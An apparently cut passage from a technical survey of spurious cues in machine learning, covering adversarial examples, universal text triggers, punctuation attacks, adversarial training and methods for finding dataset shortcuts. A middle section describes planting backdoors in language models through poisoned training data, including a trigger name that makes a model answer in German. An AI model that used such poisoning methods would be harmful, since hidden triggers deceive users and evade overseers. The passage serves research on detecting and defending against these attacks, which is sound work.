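To test the idea, researchers took a training image, say of a dog, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They labelled the image "cat", although people still saw a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

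| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call them cats in the test and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. A score of 43.7% means the invisible patterns contained information that also holds in ordinary photographs. The random labels are slightly weaker evidence because, as Gabriel Goh showed, a little visible information can leak into them.

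Non-robust features are therefore cues. They go with the right answer, but people don't use them to recognize a dog. Unlike the length of a review, they keep working on new photographs, so a network that uses them does better on ordinary tests. The attacker makes a conflicting example by changing the faint cue and leaving the visible content alone. An attack designed for one network often works on another, partly because both have learned similar cues. Among five types of network, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most vulnerable to attacks designed for the original network.

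Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples of this kind, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as a separate class of "adversarial bugs". That paper also revisits an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset that kept mainly robust features and found that ordinary training on it gave a network some resistance to attack. Removing faint cues from the data evidently solves only part of the problem, however, because with changes of up to 8/255 the network's accuracy under attack was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked images.

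#### How many inputs count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the network's classes instead of its features. They consider every possible image that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident. They then measure in how many independent directions the samples vary:

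$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $k$.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network assigned to each class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure and 20 by another. Sampled images that the network classified as cats looked like noise. The caption-matching network CLIP accepted as wide a range of images for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

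Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills nearly the whole space of images, so a photograph of a dog always has an image close by that the network labels "cat". In a simplified calculation, the average squared distance from a random image to a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. On the same scale, two random images are 512 apart. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had classes with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks had classes with about 250.

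The correlation fits the explanation, but the sampling method makes it weaker evidence. Random noise already varies in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny adjustment to call noise a cat, the adjusted samples will still vary in nearly every direction. The high count of directions may then partly reflect the fact that small changes are enough, rather than explain it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, also found attacks easier on inputs with more dimensions, but left open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

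Both accounts can be true. A network that recognises cats partly by a faint pattern will label almost anything containing that pattern as a cat, even noise, so the set of images it labels as cats would be enormous.

### Attacks that use a pattern in the dataset

An attacker can sometimes find the cue in text by counting words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for words that would push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence of SNLI's sentence pairs cut accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to at most 0.5% in three models, one of which was not used in the search. One model labelled 99.43% of these pairs "contradiction".

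To trace the cause, they ranked the words in the dataset by *pointwise mutual information*,

$$\log \frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)},$$

which is high when word $w$ occurs with label $y$ more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" came top for contradiction. Crowd workers had apparently used it when asked for a sentence that had to be false. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and took words straight from the top of the ranking. With "tv", one model's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 1.45%.

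This second experiment matters because "tv", unlike "nobody", does not suggest a denial. The attack is supposed to leave the meaning of a sentence unchanged, but putting "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" produces a broken sentence that a reader might take as a denial, in which case "contradiction" would not be clearly wrong.

The attack worked much less well on contradictions, where no added word lowered average accuracy by more than about 25 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models' cue for entailment was the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which an attacker cannot increase for every pair by adding the same word.

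Dataset patterns explained less of the attack's success on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added a short string to the paragraph containing a false answer of their choice. One model selected that answer for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Strings made from words that often appear next to real answers did only slightly better than the false answer alone, so simple word counts don't explain the attack. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, the model chose the false answer 96% to 100% of the time, which suggests that it was selecting any phrase of the right type, such as a date after "when".

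#### Punctuation and padding

In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) inserted hyphens and apostrophes into words, as in "withou't". Changing about 18% of the words this way lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4%. Two human reviewers still identified the sentiment correctly 98% of the time.

The extra symbol makes the tokenizer break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, so much of the damage probably comes from out-of-distribution input and not from a cue. Formento, Ng and Foo (2021) had earlier found something closer to a cue. They showed that adding certain symbols as padding could change a classifier's answer, and that the effective symbols differed from model to model. Unmasked padding in batches is a different problem, because it disturbs a model without favouring any particular answer.

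Removing all punctuation stops the attack but also discards information. It lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2.6 points, or by 0.6 points if the model had further training on text without punctuation. A grammar checker protected the model fairly well on film reviews, but its benefit varied widely between datasets. Padding can also disguise network traffic. In *Adversarial Pre-Padding* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2025), it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 99% to as low as 25.68%.

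### Cues planted in the training data

An attacker who can add training examples can plant a cue instead of searching for one. The planted cue, such as a name or a small mark, is called the *trigger*, and the examples that contain it are *poisoned*. A *backdoor* is the trigger together with the behaviour it is meant to set off. The model can pass every normal test because ordinary inputs lack the trigger.

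An attacker may not need much poisoned data. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even strengthen the poison's effect, although most people would expect it to dilute the poison.

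In their simplest experiment, they took a network that could already read all ten handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The data also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with no patch in that corner. Two rules fit these data: anything with the patch is a 7, or anything shaped like a 0 to 4 is a 7.

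Clarke and colleagues tested whether the network had learned the patch as a general trigger by putting it on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which the attacker had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%, because a digit's shape could no longer explain the label 7. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise. With or without the clean data, the network classified nearly all patched images of 0 to 4 as 7s.

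Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. A model can pick up a trait from another model's unrelated output if the two started out identical, but this copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 lists written for Michael still produced no German answers.

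The definition of a cue makes this less strange. If every training example mentions Michael, the name does not correlate with anything. Only when the data also include other users does the name distinguish one kind of example from another. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76. The constants were chosen by hand, so the closeness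 of 0.76 to 72% does not confirm the formula. The formula does predict that unrelated clean data will not help the attacker, which matches the German experiment, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions gave 0%.

The effect of clean examples on a trigger depends on whether they contain it. In *inoculation prompting*, a safety method, developers pair examples of bad behaviour with a prompt that asks for it, so that the model won't behave that way without the prompt. Clarke and colleagues used such a prompt when training a model on examples of cheating on tests. With the prompt present, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were clean ones with an ordinary prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), by contrast,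 researchers paired some clean answers with the inoculation prompt, creating conflicting examples that contained the trigger without the behaviour. The unwanted behaviour under that prompt then became weaker in every setup.

Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and poisoned data they made themselves, so the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain. One of the two models also learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples. Still, the experiments show that a suspicious batch of data may be harmful when mixed with other data, even if a test model trained on that batch alone shows nothing wrong.

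### Whether adversarial training helps

The standard defence against small-change attacks is *adversarial training*, in which the model trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Its weights $\theta$ have to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduces errors on the kind of attack used in training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, it cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the changes to the training inputs have to be ones chosen to mislead the network.

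But it can make a model rely more on larger cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model that predicts a number. The worst attack raises the squared error on an example to

$$\big(\lvert y - \theta^{\top}x\rvert + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attack. Training now has a reason to keep the weights small, and spreading them over more features can achieve that.

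Suppose that the cue and the content are equally large and nearly always agree. The model can put a weight of 1 on the content, or $\tfrac12$ on each. If the attack has a Euclidean limit, its effect depends on the Euclidean norm of the weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so using the cue makes the model harder to attack. If the attack has a max-norm limit, its effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way, so using the cue doesn't help. Using the cue does help under this limit when the cue is larger than the content, because a cue three times as large needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same amount to the output.

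Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained image networks with ordinary ones. One test replaced each photograph's background with one from the same class or one from a random class. Compared with the same-class background, the random one caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for an ordinary network and 18.9% for a network trained against strong Euclidean attacks. On Waterbirds, all ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks and six of the ten trained against max-norm attacks had a larger accuracy gap between agreeing and conflicting images than the ordinary networks. The linear model predicts this difference between the two kinds of adversarial training.

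Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could have explained the results. To check, Moayeri and colleagues measured how much of its ordinary accuracy each network kept on harder images. Blur and noise leave the link between object and background intact, and on blurred or noisy images the adversarially trained networks lost no more of their accuracy than the others did. They lost more than the others on photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions, so the weakness is specific to images that break familiar patterns.

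A cue can even improve a network's robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. Networks trained with a stronger correlation did better under attack, provided that the test images had the same correlation. Tramèr and colleagues describe the general problem as one of "overly robust" features, which predict the label reliably in a dataset and withstand small changes but are not what the task is about.

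More encouragingly, adversarially trained networks seem to depend on patterns that people can see. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked such networks with changes about a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs. The images that misled the networks also changed what people reported seeing at a brief glance, while random changes of the same size did not. This is compatible with Moayeri and colleagues' results, because adversarial training steers a network away from faint cues, and people can easily see a background such as a lake behind a landbird.

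Developers could also train on attacks that preserve an input's meaning, but they would have to know which changes to include and the right answer for each altered input. Even then, the gain can be modest. After Formento and colleagues trained BERT on reviews with inserted hyphens, its accuracy under the same attack rose from 29.4% to 36.8%. When they used apostrophes instead, it rose from 17.0% to 23.4%.

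## Finding the cue in a dataset or a model

An attacker who wants to use a cue and a developer who wants to remove it both have to find it first. The fastest methods use only the data and take minutes. They can show that a cue exists, but not whether a particular model relies on it. Finding that out requires testing the model, often on inputs that someone has to collect or write.

### Partial-input baselines

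A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier trained and tested on only part of each input, such as its length, its metadata or one of two sentences. The tester picks a part that should not be enough to determine the answer. If the classifier's accuracy is still well above guessing, that part contains a cue.

In SNLI, for example, the label describes how the second sentence relates to the first, so the second sentence alone should reveal little about the label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained BERT on only the second sentences. It was 70.1% accurate, compared with 88.3% with both sentences and 33% for guessing.

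A low score is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence of a pair. The rows below are code words in the first sentence and the columns are code words in the second:

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither word alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. A baseline given only one sentence would miss this cue.

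Real data can contain hidden cues in the same way. When the researchers gave BERT the second sentence plus the last noun of the first, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. One of the newly solved examples paired "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". In similar training examples, children near a camera were usually smiling, so the label was "contradiction", though a person would see none between a camera and a crying boy.

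Position can also serve as a partial input. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent's attempt went wrong. In one, τ-bench, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, position predicted the answer little better than chance.

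### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

The ISOT corpus pairs 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 98% on it, although judging whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the text. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) set out to explain those scores.

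The first baseline used only each article's subject field and classified every article correctly. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other subjects, so the field determines the label.

Many classifiers never see that field, so Verma looked for leaks in the text too. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. There were also many duplicates, and 19.4% of the test articles occurred word for word in the training set. Verma measured the effect of both on a simple linear classifier:

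| Text given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and body, unaltered | 0.994 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Agency's name removed | 0.989 |
| Both removed | 0.981 |

These leaks are obvious, but removing them lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The best of four linear classifiers still labelled 99.1% of the cleaned test articles correctly. Finding a cue therefore doesn't show that it explains the score.

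Verma next found that the remaining signal did not come from just a few words. After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the most influence on the classifier, F1 was still 0.926, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 0.933. The influential words included "said" and the names of weekdays for real articles, and "video" and "featured image" for fake ones. These words reflect the habits of a news agency and of websites, and those habits run through the whole text. As a check on the code, Verma shuffled the labels, and the classifier's performance fell to chance.

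All the audit's experiments on linear classifiers take about twelve minutes in total on an ordinary processor. They show that a classifier can score almost perfectly on this corpus using publishing style alone, but they can't rule out that another model uses the claims in the same articles.

### Testing one word at a time

A partial-input baseline shows that part of the input predicts the label, but not which words are responsible. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test each word separately. The test needs only a labelled dataset, and it produces a score for every combination of word and label:

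$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The score is the difference between the two shares, measured in standard errors.

SNLI has three equally common labels, so $p_0 = 1/3$. Suppose a word occurs 400 times, 45% of them in examples labelled "contradiction". Then

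$$z = \frac{0.45 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667/400}} = \frac{0.1167}{0.0236} \approx 4.95.$$

A word unrelated to the label would score that high about once in 2.7 million tries. But SNLI contains some 28,000 different words, and testing them all makes it more likely that one will score high by chance. Gardner and colleagues allow for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the cut-off at about 4.96, just above the score of the word in the example.

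The rarer a word is, the larger the share of its occurrences that must have the same label for it to pass the z-test's cut-off. A word seen 100 times needs about 57%, while a word seen 4,000 times needs only 37%. Pointwise mutual information, which Wallace and colleagues used to explain why adding words such as "nobody" misled models, does not account for how often a word occurs when the labels are equally common. The z-test also finds frequent words that lean only slightly towards one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" scored highest for "neutral" and "there" for "entailment", which people would be unlikely to guess from reading examples.

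Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the tilt. Suppose that a dataset has two labels, "amazing" would be equally common with both, and the people collecting reviews discard a share $r$ of the negative ones that contain it. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r},$$

or 52.6% if they discard one in ten. That figure stays the same however many reviews they collect, but in a larger dataset it is more likely to pass the test.

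Gardner and colleagues also checked whether these words affect models. They gave a classifier trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest scores to the 50 with the lowest. The classifier assigned the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. These inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the same words may have less influence in a full sentence.

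#### Whether every correlated word is suspect

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. For example, a film review can use "amazing" sarcastically or after "not", and a competent reader takes the context into account. They accept that the word is useful for sorting reviews accurately, but they are concerned with datasets meant to test understanding, which a model should not be able to solve from isolated words.

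Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with the example "the pizza was amazing". If both "pizza" and "amazing" are more common in positive reviews, the z-test would flag both. But it's easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

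Eisenstein also shows how rarely a dataset could meet the stricter standard. In a simple example, each review consists of a food, a verb and an adjective. A positive review might say that the pizza "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one that it "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". The verb and the adjective would each be uncorrelated with the sentiment only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones had a negated verb, which isn't how real reviewers write. Even in such a dataset, changing either word would reverse the sentiment, so a word can affect the sentiment without being correlated with it.

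On this view, a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a harmful cue, and someone who knows the task has to judge which correlations are harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates correlated features that the label depends on from those that are irrelevant to it. A model should ignore only the irrelevant ones.

Eisenstein's argument is the better one for the purpose of finding cues that mislead a model. A list that treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike is useful as a shortlist, but removing everything on it would also remove much of the content.

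### Harder splits and second datasets

A developer can start testing a model without writing any new examples, by changing how existing data are divided into training and test sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, trained models on shorter sentences and tested them on roughly the longest tenth. They also tried an *adversarial split*, which picks test examples that differ as much as possible from the training data, and new text of the kind that users would expect the model to handle. The table shows how much of a random guesser's error the models eliminated in four of the seven tasks:

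| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Detecting swapped words | 80.8% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 45.0% |
| Classifying news headlines | 68.1% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Predicting emojis | 12.5% | 19.6% | −4.0% | 9.1% |

The models did better on the longest sentences than on new text in five of the seven tasks, and better on the adversarial split than on new text in four. Passing either test is therefore only weak evidence that a model will handle new text well.

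If a model fails on a test set split by sentence length, the result is ambiguous, because long sentences may simply be harder. Splitting by length also doesn't ensure that length points to the wrong label in the test set. Baillargeon and Lamontagne ensured this by reversing the link between length and label.

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) provides software with 31 ways to split a dataset. On five text-classification datasets, adversarial splits lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points. But one split of SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, had no effect. Its training sentences averaged 7.2 words and its test sentences 15.3, and a separate classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. The model was about equally accurate on short and long sentences, so the difference in length didn't lower its accuracy.

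Another of their splits comes closer to a test for shortcuts. It groups similar examples, trains on those with the most common label in each group, and tests on the exceptions and the examples closest to them. This lowered accuracy by 10.5 to 34.1 points, but it doesn't identify the cue. The split also makes the pattern stronger in the training data than in the whole dataset, so the result shows what a model can learn from skewed data, not how much a model trained on the whole dataset relies on the cue.

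Knowledge of the data can suggest a better split than a random one. Verma trained fake-news classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 on a random split to 0.807 on the new subjects, but much of this drop occurred because only 11.9% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46.1% before. With the original proportion restored, F1 was 0.943. The language model DistilBERT scored 0.999 on the random split but 0.689 on the new subjects, even with the original proportion restored. Its score on validation articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the problem. Splitting the corpus by date hardly affected either model, presumably because the publishers' styles changed little over the period.

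Verma then tested the models on LIAR, an independent collection of short political statements with ratings from fact-checkers. The models' AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, where random guessing gives 0.5. None of the three was as accurate as a rule that calls every statement true.

Testing a model on a second dataset changes many things at once. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles average 415, so the models faced unfamiliar lengths as well as new sources. Haroon's test on a second Urdu corpus had a similar problem. Such tests show whether the whole rule a model learned works elsewhere, but a failure doesn't show which part of the rule was at fault.

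### Edits that should and should not change the answer

Editing an input lets testers change one property at a time. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that alters the right answer, such as replacing "delighted" with "disappointed" in a review. An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, such as by adding a neutral paragraph about the delivery. Testers need both, because a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, and one that switches between two labels after any edit can pass every sensitivity test.

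A *contrast set* is a group of slightly different versions of one test example, each with its own correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent only if it gets every version right. Experts usually have to write the versions, which makes the method expensive. An inconsistent model has missed a change that matters, but this may be because it relied on a cue or because it can't do the task. The puzzle studies separated these two explanations by also moving the altered puzzles to new settings, which removed the familiar wording but kept the reasoning.

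Edits can also show whether a model uses a cue that a partial-input baseline has found. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took sentence pairs that a baseline had labelled correctly from one sentence. They edited the other sentence so that the right answer changed, then tested models that read both. These models still used the edited sentence, even where the unedited one strongly suggested the old answer. Unlike the baseline, which receives only part of the input, a model trained on the full input does not have to rely on the cue.

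*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model that looks for the error in the record of an AI agent's run depends on a particular cue. The test edits the record to move the cue and leaves the error where it was. If the model changes its answer, the cue must have caused the change. A model may depend on the cue even if its answer doesn't move to the cue's new position, so the method also checks whether accuracy falls.

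### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with a true and a false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to pick out the true answers without reading the questions. They gave a linear classifier six measurements of each answer:

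- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with one
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the share of words that are not repeats

The classifier was 68.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, a larger drop than removing any other measurement caused.

The questions concern misconceptions, so a true answer will often deny something, and its negative wording is partly a result of its being true. A model could still learn to prefer denials without knowing any of the facts.

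Other benchmarks are easier to judge. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognise invented answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six measurements gave an AUROC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same cue. The AUROC for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 0.509, about the same as guessing.

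To test whether the cues mislead models, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer was long, hedged and negative and the true answer was a plain positive statement. They tested nine linear classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, each of which took a language model's internal representations as input. Five did worse than guessing. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B was right on 26.7% of the new pairs and 63.4% of 131 naturally worded pairs. A classifier based on Gemma 2 scored about 64% on both sets, so the same training data did not mislead every model.

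The two sets cover different topics, which confounds the comparison. Better evidence comes from retraining the Llama-based classifier on 476 TruthfulQA pairs that the researchers had selected to weaken the cues. It then scored 45.0% on the reversed pairs, compared with an average of 24.2% after training on 476 randomly chosen pairs. The cues in the training data must have caused much of the failure. But these are small classifiers trained on the benchmark, and the experiment doesn't show how much the cues contribute to a chat assistant's TruthfulQA score.

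The audit also has the weakness that Feng and colleagues identified. Its six measurements are specific to English and use only the answers, so a dataset that passes could still contain a cue in the topic, or one that appears only when the question and answer are read together.

### Proposing cues and checking them automatically

The methods so far depend on someone suspecting the right cue. Ravuru and Srivastava automated that step in UNMASK, which starts from labelled examples and a trained classifier and returns a list of patterns that the classifier appears to use. On MNLI, it worked as follows:

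1. GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns. It wrote each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
2. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.
3. A statistical test kept patterns that were linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation. Filtering and ranking these left ten.
4. A screening test looked at examples where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, and checked whether the classifier chose that label unusually often.
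5. GPT-4o edited each pattern out of real examples. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the right answer had not changed.

A pattern passed if its removal lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant. These are five of the ten patterns:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
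|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | yes | no |
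| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

All ten patterns passed the screening in step 4 for both models, but the edits confirmed only six for RoBERTa. Errors on natural conflicting examples can therefore suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use, presumably because those examples have other things in common.

The verdict in the last row is less certain than it looks. Removing that pattern lowered BERT's probability by more than removing the pattern in the row above, which passed. But UNMASK had only 27 usable pairs for the last pattern, so by Ravuru and Srivastava's calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They think the models probably don't use the pattern, but the data are also compatible with BERT using it.

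Faulty edits are another possible source of error. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the right answer. On MNLI, 45 of 50 did, and the failures included changes such as "never" to "rarely". If an edit makes a contradiction less clear, the model should become less confident, and that drop can be mistaken for reliance on a cue. Faulty edits can't easily explain the patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's confidence barely changed on the same edited sentences, but they could inflate the effects found in both models. Removing several patterns at once when they occur in the same example could inflate these effects too, so each figure is an upper limit for a single pattern.

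In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK again selected ten patterns. Six contained terms for demographic groups, and together covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing only men and women. Ranking single words by pointwise mutual information recovered none of the eight, since the top ten words were all insults. UNMASK's pattern with the largest effect was also a set of insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to them is at least partly using content. The edits can show that a pattern influences a model, but a person still has to judge whether that influence is appropriate.

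As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at film reviews, where words such as "terrible" and "superb" were strongly linked to the labels. Thirteen patterns of this kind occurred often enough to test, and none passed. Removing them while preserving the sentiment had almost no effect on BERT. The z-test would flag such words, but the model could evidently recognise the same opinion in other words, which supports Eisenstein's point about "amazing". They ran this check only once, with one type of model.

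UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most differences in topic and style. In Verma's corpus, it would probably find the name "Reuters" but miss the agency's writing style, which was enough for a near-perfect score without the name.

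## Building datasets and training so that the cue does not pay

A cue helps a model during training only because it predicts the label. Once a developer knows the cue, the most direct remedy is to change the data until

$$P(y \mid a) = P(y),$$

where $a$ is the cue and $y$ the label. Using the cue on its own is then no better than guessing. If the developer can't change the data enough, changing the training procedure can help too, although most such methods need labels that show which examples have the cue.

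### Matching the classes on length

A developer can match two classes on length by sorting the examples into bands and keeping equally many of each class in every band. For a hypothetical collection of 3,000 reviews, this might look as follows:

| Length in tokens | Positive | Negative | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 51–150 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Over 150 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

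Before matching, a rule based on these bands gets 2,300 of the 3,000 reviews right, or 76.7%. After matching, it gets 50% right, but only 1,400 reviews are left. Within a band, reviews in one class may still be slightly longer. Narrower bands reduce that difference but usually discard more reviews.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tested a cruder version on the reviews whose lengths they had skewed. They removed every review with a length that only one class had. Their other remedy kept all the reviews and changed their lengths. It inserted gaps into reviews of the short class, on average about 15 for every 100 tokens, and replaced some pairs of neighbouring words in the long class with a single gap. RoBERTa then filled the gaps with words of its own. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test sets:

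| Reviews and initial overlap in length | No remedy | Removing reviews | Rewriting reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon, none | 53.2% | not possible | 62.8% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp, none | 56.0% | not possible | 69.0% |

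Removing reviews worked about as well as training on the original, unskewed data. With 25% overlap on Yelp, removal left only reviews of roughly 100 to 150 tokens, yet the model classified 97.5% of reviews of all lengths correctly. RoBERTa's pretraining probably made this possible, and a harder task might need more of the discarded examples.

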